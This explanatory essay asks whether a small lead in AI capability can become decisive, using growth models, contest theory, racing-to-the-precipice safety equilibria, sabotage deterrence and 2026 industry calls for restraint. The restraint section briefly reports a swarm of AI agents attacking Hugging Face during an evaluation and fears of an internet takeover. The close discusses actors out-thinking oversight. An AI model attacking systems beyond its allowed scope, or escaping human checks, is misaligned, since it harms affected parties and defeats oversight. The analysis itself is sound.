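A negative λ means that the gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies, hires and builds. A positive λ₁ means that technology reinforces itself, as it would if better AI produced still better AI. The first equation has a "min" because a leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The τ term is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

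### When the gap closes

The simplest case is a world with plenty of hardware and fast investment, after the head start has ended. Only two equations then matter:

dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = ρT + λ₂D

Suppose that both gaps grow at the same rate, g. Then gT = λ₁T + βD and gD = ρT + λ₂D. Moving the λ terms to the left and multiplying the two equations together gives (g − λ₁)(g − λ₂) = βρ, or

g² − (λ₁ + λ₂)g + (λ₁λ₂ − βρ) = 0

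This equation has two solutions for g. They add up to λ₁ + λ₂, and their product is λ₁λ₂ − βρ. The gap closes only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

In words, the two self-feedbacks together must shrink the gap, and catching up must be stronger than the loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. λ₂ is always negative in Sytsma's ranges, so a positive λ₁ makes λ₁λ₂ negative and violates the second condition.

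Sytsma gives several sets of illustrative values. In "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the follower catches up. In "development flywheel", the follower copies quickly, but the leader learns a lot from deployment.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| Catching up (λ₁λ₂) | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Loop (βρ) | 0.005 | 0.81 |
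| Larger solution for g | −0.18 | 0.7 |

The larger solution determines the long-run outcome. In the scaling wall case, the gap shrinks at about 18% a year, so it halves roughly every four years. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income has 1.4 times the follower's income after four years and 1.2 times after eight.

In the flywheel case the gap doubles about once a year, even though each self-feedback is negative. The gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling it squares the ratio. A 10% lead in income grows to 21% after one year. After three years the leader earns a little over twice as much as its rival, and after five years more than 20 times as much.

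### Reinvesting in chips

The flywheel can't keep up that pace for long. The deployment gap soon outgrows the hardware gap, and the leader then has more uses for AI than chips to run it on. From that point hardware sets the limit on learning and on income, and the two equations that matter are:

dT/dt = λ₁T + βH

dH/dt = μT + (λ₃ + μ)H

By the same reasoning, the gap closes only if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ. In the flywheel case, λ₃ is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the second condition fails, with 0.02 on the left side and 0.09 on the right. The gap still grows, but at a rate of about 0.15 instead of 0.7, and it takes four and a half years to double.

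A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader without letting the follower catch up. The leader's extra income buys more chips, so it can run more AI and learn more from it, which raises its income again. If the leader reinvested nothing, the gap would close. With the other flywheel values unchanged, the gap starts to grow once μ passes about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale corresponds to spending about 3.6% of national income on AI infrastructure. For comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was running at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output.

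### 4,000 simulated races

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. The results for the shortest and longest head starts were:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
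|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

To reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The length of the head start strongly affected how often the gap grew that large, but hardly affected whether it closed. A mid-range head start of three months puts the leader only about 13% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware before any feedback begins, so this result gives some support to the idea that a small lead can become a large one.

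In runs where the income gap grew but did not reach 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

Technology was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma counts 82 runs that reached it without self-reinforcing technology, nearly all of them through reinvestment in hardware. Only two of these relied on the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly enough to do so usually runs short of chips. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with it took only three years.

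### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times the follower's income. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI, so the leader earns and learns less from deployment. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

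| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The contrast partly reflects how large Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, but the positive values of λ₁ go up to 0.50. In most of the explosive runs, technology therefore kept reinforcing itself after the policy began. A policy that cut λ₁ by 0.3 would do far better in the model, though it is hard to say how a government could achieve that. The figures for the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

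Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The explosive runs fit this, since strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of them when it began early. In the other runs, force seems to matter at least as much as timing, because strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial.

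### Why the shares are not probabilities

The share of runs that reach 100-fold depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. λ₁ ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of its range is positive, and every run with a positive value diverges. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached 100-fold. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did. For somebody who doubts that AI research will feed on itself, the relevant figure is therefore 5% rather than the 50% across all runs.

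The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after the follower copies what it can. How much of the gain remains after copying is the question in dispute.

The ranges for learning and adoption also favour divergence. No historical evidence exists for either, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints, βρ is 0.25, while the other ranges allow a catch-up effect of at most 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. So with ample hardware, even middling values of β and ρ make the gap grow. The range for λ₂ does have some historical basis, because it draws on how quickly people adopted smartphones.

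The equations are also linear, with values that stay fixed for 20 years. In the model, a leader whose AI improves itself never runs out of improvements. A shortage of hardware can slow a growing gap, but the catch-up effect is no stronger for a follower that is 50 times poorer than the leader than for one that is 5% poorer. In practice, a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma concedes that if catching up became stronger as the gap widened, many of the runaway gaps would level off at a very large but finite size.

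The final size of the income gap depends on how much faster the follower catches up as the gap in technology or deployment widens. In the flywheel case with ample hardware, if each unit of that gap adds 0.1 to the speed at which the follower closes it, the income gap levels off with the leader earning more than a million times as much as the follower. If each unit adds 0.5, the leader ends up earning about 16 times as much. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth.

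### From economies to companies

Frontier developers are far more interconnected than two rival economies. They sell to many of the same customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from some of the same cloud companies, so each part of the feedback loop works differently for them.

Adoption probably shifts faster between companies than between countries, because a customer can switch to a better model in much less time than a country needs to rebuild an industry. A small lead in capability could therefore quickly win a developer a lot of business. But customers can switch back just as easily, and the top model has usually kept its place for only weeks. A business that uses two developers' models also teaches both of them what it needs, so the leader doesn't keep all of that learning to itself.

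The largest difference is that an economy has to pay for most of its chips out of its own income, while a company can spend investors' money for years before it makes a profit. Google and Meta can also use income from their other businesses. A follower with little AI revenue can therefore keep buying chips, which weakens the link between income and hardware that the model's slower route to dominance depends on.

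Investors could also strengthen that link by no longer funding the follower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes a hypothetical leader whose far better demonstrations attract so much investment that it buys the vast majority of AI compute. Suppliers have a reason to resist this, since a chip maker is in a stronger position with five large customers than with one.

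A 100-fold gap also means less between companies than between economies. Many large firms have 100 times the revenue of a small competitor without having power over anyone else. If one economy were 100 times as large as its rival, it would produce about 99% of their combined output. To become that important, a company would have to outgrow the economy around it as well as its rivals.

### Can anyone outgrow their trading partners?

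It is hard for a leader to outgrow everyone else because its growth depends on trading with them. It needs other people to supply minerals, machines and factories and to buy its products, and they want something in return. Trade can let a small economy grow much faster than the rest of the world, but this advantage fades as the economy becomes large. Suppose the leader has an income of 10, the rest of the world has 90, and a year of new trade adds 5 to each. The leader grows by 50% and everyone else by less than 6%. If both start at 50, the same gains make both grow by 10%.

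Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, give a more formal version. In their model, each country makes its own kinds of goods. A country that builds up capital faster than the others produces more of its goods, and their price falls on the world market. If its output doubles and the price drops by 30%, for example, its earnings rise by only 40%. Further investment then earns a lower return, while the rest of the world benefits from cheaper imports. Even a small amount of trade gives all countries the same growth rate in the long run, so some end up richer than others but the gap stops widening. In their data, each extra percentage point of growth was associated, other things being equal, with a 0.6-point fall in a country's export prices relative to its import prices.

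Sytsma's model leaves out trade in goods and services, which Sytsma says could widen or narrow the gap. The price effect applies most to the hardware loop, where the leader mainly accumulates more of the same thing. It applies less to a leader whose technology keeps pulling ahead, because the basic version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model holds technology differences fixed. The effect also depends on specialisation, because a leader whose AI and robots could make anything would need other people's goods less.

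Davidson gives the best reply to the objection. He considers the case where AI can do both mental and physical work, so that an economy can turn its output directly into more workers. Growth might then keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists don't expect this. If the leader's output is 50% larger than the follower's and growth starts at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead on the same path. If growth then speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

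Trade lets countries compete as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them, and threatening to do so would help it get terms that preserved its lead. Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought suggests that even if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

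The argument applies only to a country or group that already has more than half of world output. No single country is close, though the United States and its allies together have slightly more than half. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and that a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would give the United States a share of about 70%. The precedent is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and went from 1% to 8%.

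Davidson himself is more worried about copying. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and every sale would spread know-how. Their AI would show German workers, for example, how to build better robots in German factories. A government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose a lot of money. He concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

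Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as people do, engineers elsewhere will still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that copying would also speed up if the followers had good AI of their own or could rent the leader's. Their disagreement was about how capable the followers' AI would be during those months, so a close race in AI makes it harder for the leader to outgrow the world.

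Davidson also asked whether one company could overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI reaches human level. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company would have much better AI by the time it tried to overtake the world, but he would still bet against it succeeding.

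Suppliers are another obstacle. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. If a follower is close enough to be worth waiting for, ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could overcome this by hiring ASML's staff, paying its suppliers to switch sides or buying the company. Davidson expected replacing ASML to take many months, which could use up most of the lead.

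### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it tried to keep its methods to itself. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, British law forbade skilled mechanics to leave the country until 1825 and banned the export of textile machinery until 1843. Many mechanics left anyway. William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building cotton-spinning equipment with his sons in what is now Belgium in 1799. In 1817 his son John built a large industrial enterprise in Liège.

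Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used government records to trace these controls from 1780 to 1843 and found that they became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. In August 1843, a speaker in the British parliament called the export ban "nugatory" in practice (Hansard), and a customs official had said much the same in 1824. Exporters shipped banned machines in pieces or through the coastal trade, and the ban did not cover some of the newest and most valuable machines.

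In Sytsma's model, this means the follower's ability to catch up was stronger than the leader's feedback loop. But copying alone doesn't explain why the United States went on to overtake Britain. Crafts (1998), in *Forging Ahead and Falling Behind*, argues that early industrial Britain had a low potential for growth by later standards and that American growth was quite different in kind. He points to natural resources and to learning tied to particular places. In Sytsma's equations, a follower can at most draw level, so they leave out the possibility that it finds a stronger loop of its own and overtakes the leader.

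AI developers can sell a model's work while keeping the model on their own servers. British machine makers lacked this advantage, because anyone who bought a spinning machine could take it apart. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would also prevent rivals from distilling it. Britain's controls had to hold for decades, but a developer might need to keep its secrets for only a few months if progress became as fast as Kokotajlo expects.

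## How the race for the lead changes what developers do

In a contest, a developer has to outperform its rivals, whereas its success at a long job or a difficult exploit doesn't depend on what they can do. If two trading firms notice the same underpriced share, the quicker firm buys it and the other gets nothing, even if it was almost as quick. Contests are therefore another way for small differences in skill to become large differences in results. A company that expects the winner to take nearly everything also has a strong reason to hurry, which affects how carefully it works.

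### How decisive a small advantage is

Economists often model a contest with a *contest success function*, which converts each side's strength into a chance of winning. If one side has strength a and the other has strength b, the first side wins with probability

aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how much strength affects who wins. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and as m rises the stronger side wins more often.

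| Stronger side's advantage | Chance of winning at m = 1 | At m = 10 | At m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 100% | 67% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

If two rivals have strengths a and b, the first rival's odds of winning are (a/b)ᵐ, so at m = 50 a 10% advantage in strength gives odds of about 117 to 1. The probability of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as the one behind the ECI, with a rival in place of a benchmark, the logarithm of strength in place of capability, and m in place of the slope.

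A contest decided over many rounds has a higher m than any single round. At m = 1, a side with a 10% advantage wins 52.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 independent rounds, it wins the majority about 93% of the time, the same chance it would have in a single round with an m of about 27. A trading firm with a slight edge can therefore lose nearly half its trades and still be likely to profit over a year. When trades depend on speed, even a single trade has a high m, because the second-fastest firm gets nothing. Markets where every user wants the service that everybody else uses also have a high m. Medical research has a low m, because two teams can each find a useful drug.

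It is harder to estimate m for computer security. When an attacker and a defender are looking for the same unknown flaw, whoever finds it first gets most of the benefit, which suggests a high m. But the defender can design the network, read its own code and start months earlier, and once it has repaired a flaw, a better model doesn't help the attacker exploit it. In October, an open-weight model well behind the leaders was able to break into Firefox because Mozilla's fixes had not yet reached users.

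A high m favors the stronger side, which may not be the company with the best model, because strength also depends on how many copies a company can run. Suppose strength equals the skill of each copy multiplied by the number of copies. If each copy of Alder's model is 10% more skilled than Birch's, but Birch can run four times as many copies, then Birch is about 3.6 times as strong overall and almost always wins at m = 10.

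Small gains in strength are more tempting when a small lead is more likely to decide the race, which a higher value of m represents. When two sides are level, becoming 1% stronger raises a side's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point at m = 1 and by 12 points at m = 50. For a side that is already 10% ahead at m = 50, the same gain adds only 0.3 points. If skipping a week of safety tests would make a developer 1% stronger, the temptation to skip them is greatest when the race is close and m is high.

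### Superstars and the AI market

*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. The explanation depends on two conditions. First, customers must see a worse performer as a poor substitute, as patients do with a surgeon who saves fewer lives. Second, the best performer must be able to serve many more people at little extra cost, as a singer can by selling recordings.

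Suppose that customers value a job at $10.50 if Alder's model does it and $10 if Birch's does, and that each job costs either company $2 to run. Birch can't charge less than $2 without losing money, so Alder can charge $2.49 and win every customer with a model that is 5% better. Alder earns only 49 cents a job, though, because customers will pay at most 50 cents more for its model than for Birch's. If Birch can run a job for $1, it can charge $1.49 and win every customer with the worse model, because Alder would have to sell at a loss to compete.

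The AI market fits Rosen's theory only partly. Anthropic has earned a lot from being at or near the top. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put its annualized revenue at more than $65 billion and attributed the growth to coding and agent work. But they also reported that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The two figures are some months apart, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT, but cheaper models clearly still have many customers.

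The number of tokens a developer sells is a poor guide to its revenue, because tokens from open models sell for much less. The leaders seem to charge high prices for work where quality matters most, while much other work goes to whoever can do it cheaply. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that open models will become good enough to destroy the leaders' profit margins. That outcome would be nearly the opposite of a superstar market.

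Rosen's second condition fits AI less well than the first. Selling another copy of a song costs almost nothing, but every job an AI model does uses computing power. A leader that runs short of chips has to raise its prices or turn customers away, and rivals can serve the customers it loses. The condition would hold better if chips became plentiful. Customers would also care more about quality if they used AI to compete with one another. A trading firm, for example, might pay a great deal for a model slightly better than its competitors'.

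Developers can race for a prize nobody has won yet. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Even a modest chance at a large share of that would justify a lot of spending, and possibly a lot of risk.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a decisive prize could affect caution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

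A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

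se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They choose less safety when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and more when μ is larger, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up the chase when these are equal, which happens at

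s = Δ/e

At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster 90% of the time. A leader that is 0.5 ahead causes one 50% of the time. Once the lead (Δ) is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
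|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has to choose one level of safety for every situation, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Today's developers can see one another's benchmark scores, so their position is closest to the last column, although they know less about one another's unreleased models.

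Extra teams nearly always make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. When μ (the importance of skill) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows μ or e for real companies. The direction of the results depends on the assumption that precautions only slow a team down. Anthropic's chief executive rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he describes a "race to the top" in which safety helps a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies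 then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a team can sometimes raise both c and s.

Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which he thinks is a bad trade when even the best safety practices are inadequate. A company could also set a good example from second place. Neither writer measures the two effects, so it is hard to tell which is larger.

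### Whether a large lead is safer

The formula s = Δ/e summarizes the argument for a large lead. A developer two years ahead can spend six months checking a dangerous model and still finish comfortably first, but a developer two months ahead can't, and may not dare to stop at all. Amodei applies this reasoning to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over China's. He argued that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than that.

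Chinese models are only a few months behind, so US developers could slow down by only a few months without losing their lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would still want the US to stay ahead.

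A leader also has to know how large its lead is. If Anthropic had relied on its forecast for Mythos Preview and planned a six-month safety review, OpenAI would have matched it on most hacking tasks within the first month. And a leader with plenty of time may use it to get further ahead rather than to work on safety.

A larger lead can make the race more dangerous by frightening rivals. The racing model treats the lead (Δ) and enmity (e) as independent, but a rival's enmity probably depends on what it expects the winner to do. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its rivals expect that they could live with its success, so e is 0.25. The leader's safety level is then 0.8. If the lead doubles to 0.4 but the rivals come to believe that defeat would be permanent and total, e rises to 1 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.4.

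In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the US gained an overwhelming advantage, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If China's leaders thought US domination was likely, they might act while they still could, even without knowing how it would happen.

A government has more reason to sabotage the leader if it expects defeat to be severe and permanent. Suppose it rates the harm of permanent defeat at 100, thinks defeat is 20% likely, and expects sabotage to halve that chance. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 10, so the government will consider it if the downsides, including the risk of retaliation, are below 10. If it expects a milder defeat, with a harm of 20, the downsides have to be below 2. A leader can therefore make an attack less attractive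 by convincing its rivals that they would keep their independence and share in the benefits, though such promises are hard to believe when nobody could enforce them afterwards.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this willingness to strike first could keep the peace. They reason that any major power would act to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. The threatened power could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as physically attacking data centres. Because data centres are large and hard to protect, a government that wanted to dominate others with AI would expect sabotage and might not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear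 doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

If deterrence worked this way, a small lead could not easily become decisive, because rivals would interrupt the leader before it finished. The threat of attack would also give the leader a reason to be open about its projects, so that rivals didn't attack by mistake.

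The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. That requires knowing how far a secret project has progressed, which could be hard to detect because a software-driven intelligence explosion could run on chips that were serving customers a week earlier. If software progressed at ten times its recent pace, waiting even a few months could be too long. But acting too early, on a false alarm, could start a war between nuclear powers.

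Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer can keep copies of its models and code in many places, so destroying one data centre would only delay it. Supporters of the strategy can answer that a delay may be enough, and that even an unreliable threat could discourage a cautious leader. Their argument seems more convincing for a project that needs years and enormous new data centres than for one that could succeed in months on existing chips.

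Companies have weaker means of stopping a leading developer than governments do, but they too can act before it wins. They can hire its researchers, offer its suppliers better terms or lobby for restrictions on it. Such moves would make the leader less secure and more inclined to hurry.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of rival developers publicly agreed that they should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had been speeding up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay within about an hour and Sam Altman of OpenAI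 within three. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it that evening.

The AI companies whose leaders called for restraint went on competing. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather have everybody slow down than have everybody race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to begin one. Calling for restraint while racing doesn't prove hypocrisy, though endorsing an essay requires so little sacrifice that it doesn't prove sincerity either.

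Critics had less generous explanations. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor. *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”* (Du Hengfeng, 2026), a commentary in China's National Business Daily, argued that slower training would save the companies a lot of money. A company that slows alone looks weak to investors, but if its rivals slow too, the decision looks industry-wide. Du still expected the race to continue, partly because Google and Meta had the profits to pay for it. Karpf noted that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his own company was winning.

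METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gave the critics some support. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the assessment ran from mid-August to late October, so Amodei's essay appeared in the middle of it. But the comparison covers a whole year, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September.

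Anthropic then took some steps alone. It invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which would help with the prisoner's dilemma by letting rivals check whether a promise is being kept. In the racing model, publishing a company's capabilities can make its rivals less careful. The model doesn't cover publishing a company's precautions, which might reassure rivals. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and describes the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure.

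Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are the middle of wide ranges.

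Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He assumed that dangerous levels of capability might be six generations of models away, so the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic could probably have waited longer, because its lead on the ECI in November was worth about three months of progress, though its lead over a rival's unreleased models may have been smaller. It behaved like the leader in the racing model, which takes some precautions but far fewer than it would if nobody were chasing it.

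OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defends competition, partly because competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Armstrong and colleagues instead suggested that teams merge, since fewer teams usually meant a safer race. A merger would remove the pressure to cut corners, but also the rivals that keep a leading developer from dictating terms.

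## What a leading developer could do with its advantage

A developer with the best model gains power only if it can use the model to get results that others would resist or can't match. It could do this by dominating a market, gaining an advantage in hacking or war, influencing politics, or controlling access to a capability that other people need. It has no power over people who can refuse its terms or get nearly the same thing elsewhere.

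| Route to power | What the leader needs besides a better model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | Chips, capital, and customers who would find it expensive to leave | Rivals, suppliers, competition authorities |
| Cyber or military advantage | People willing to attack, knowledge of the targets and, for war, weapons and factories | Defenders, police, armed states |
| Political influence | Money, trusted channels, and decision-makers who will listen | Voters, journalists, courts, opposing lobbyists |
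| Control of access | Secrecy, good security, and a capability that nobody else offers | Rivals with a similar model, governments, thieves |

### Markets, attacks and politics

A lead in quality gives a developer little power over customers who can leave cheaply. Suppose a bank pays one developer, Alder, $10 million a year, and a rival, Birch, catches up and offers an equally good model for the same price. If moving the bank's software and staff to Birch's model would cost $2 million, Alder can charge almost $12 million for the next year before the bank saves money by leaving. If moving would cost $200,000, Alder can charge only about $10.2 million. A temporary lead of a few months is therefore worth most to a developer that uses it to build its model deeply into its customers' work. Signing up those customers takes time, though, and suppliers and competition authorities can respond in the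 meantime.

An advantage in hacking can take effect much faster. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that two AI models have now solved the hardest hacking test built by AISI, the UK institute that tested Mythos Preview, even though the test contained no planted flaw. Most real attackers get by with much less capable tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC mainly blames widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and none of the weaknesses exploited were new. A better model adds little against a victim that hasn't installed its updates, but it matters more against a well-defended bank or ministry, where a weaker model may fail every time.

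A company that attacked such a target would be committing a serious crime and would need staff willing to take part, so this kind of advantage is more useful to a state. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Outside cyberspace, the state would also need factories, weapons and trained forces. Like an arms maker, the developer would have strong bargaining power only if the state had no other supplier.

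Small changes can matter in politics because many decisions have a threshold. If a chamber of 100 members is about to defeat a bill by 52 votes to 48, changing three minds passes it. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged or secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers. But opponents can argue back with models that are nearly as good, and a later vote or a court can reverse the result. It is also unclear how much a better model would help a skilled lobbyist.

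The gains from a lead can outlast the lead. A developer that stole documents while it was ahead would still have them after its rivals caught up, and a secret software flaw it had found would stay useful until someone else found and fixed it. A two-month lead could therefore give a developer power for much longer, if that were enough time to collect something lasting.

### When one side can out-think all the others

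Courts, competitors, legislatures and rival states limit one another's power because each can notice what the others are doing, understand it and respond in time. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that an intelligence explosion could give one actor that ability. For example, a regulator can't object to a plan it doesn't understand, and a court can't stop a plan that is completed before the hearing.

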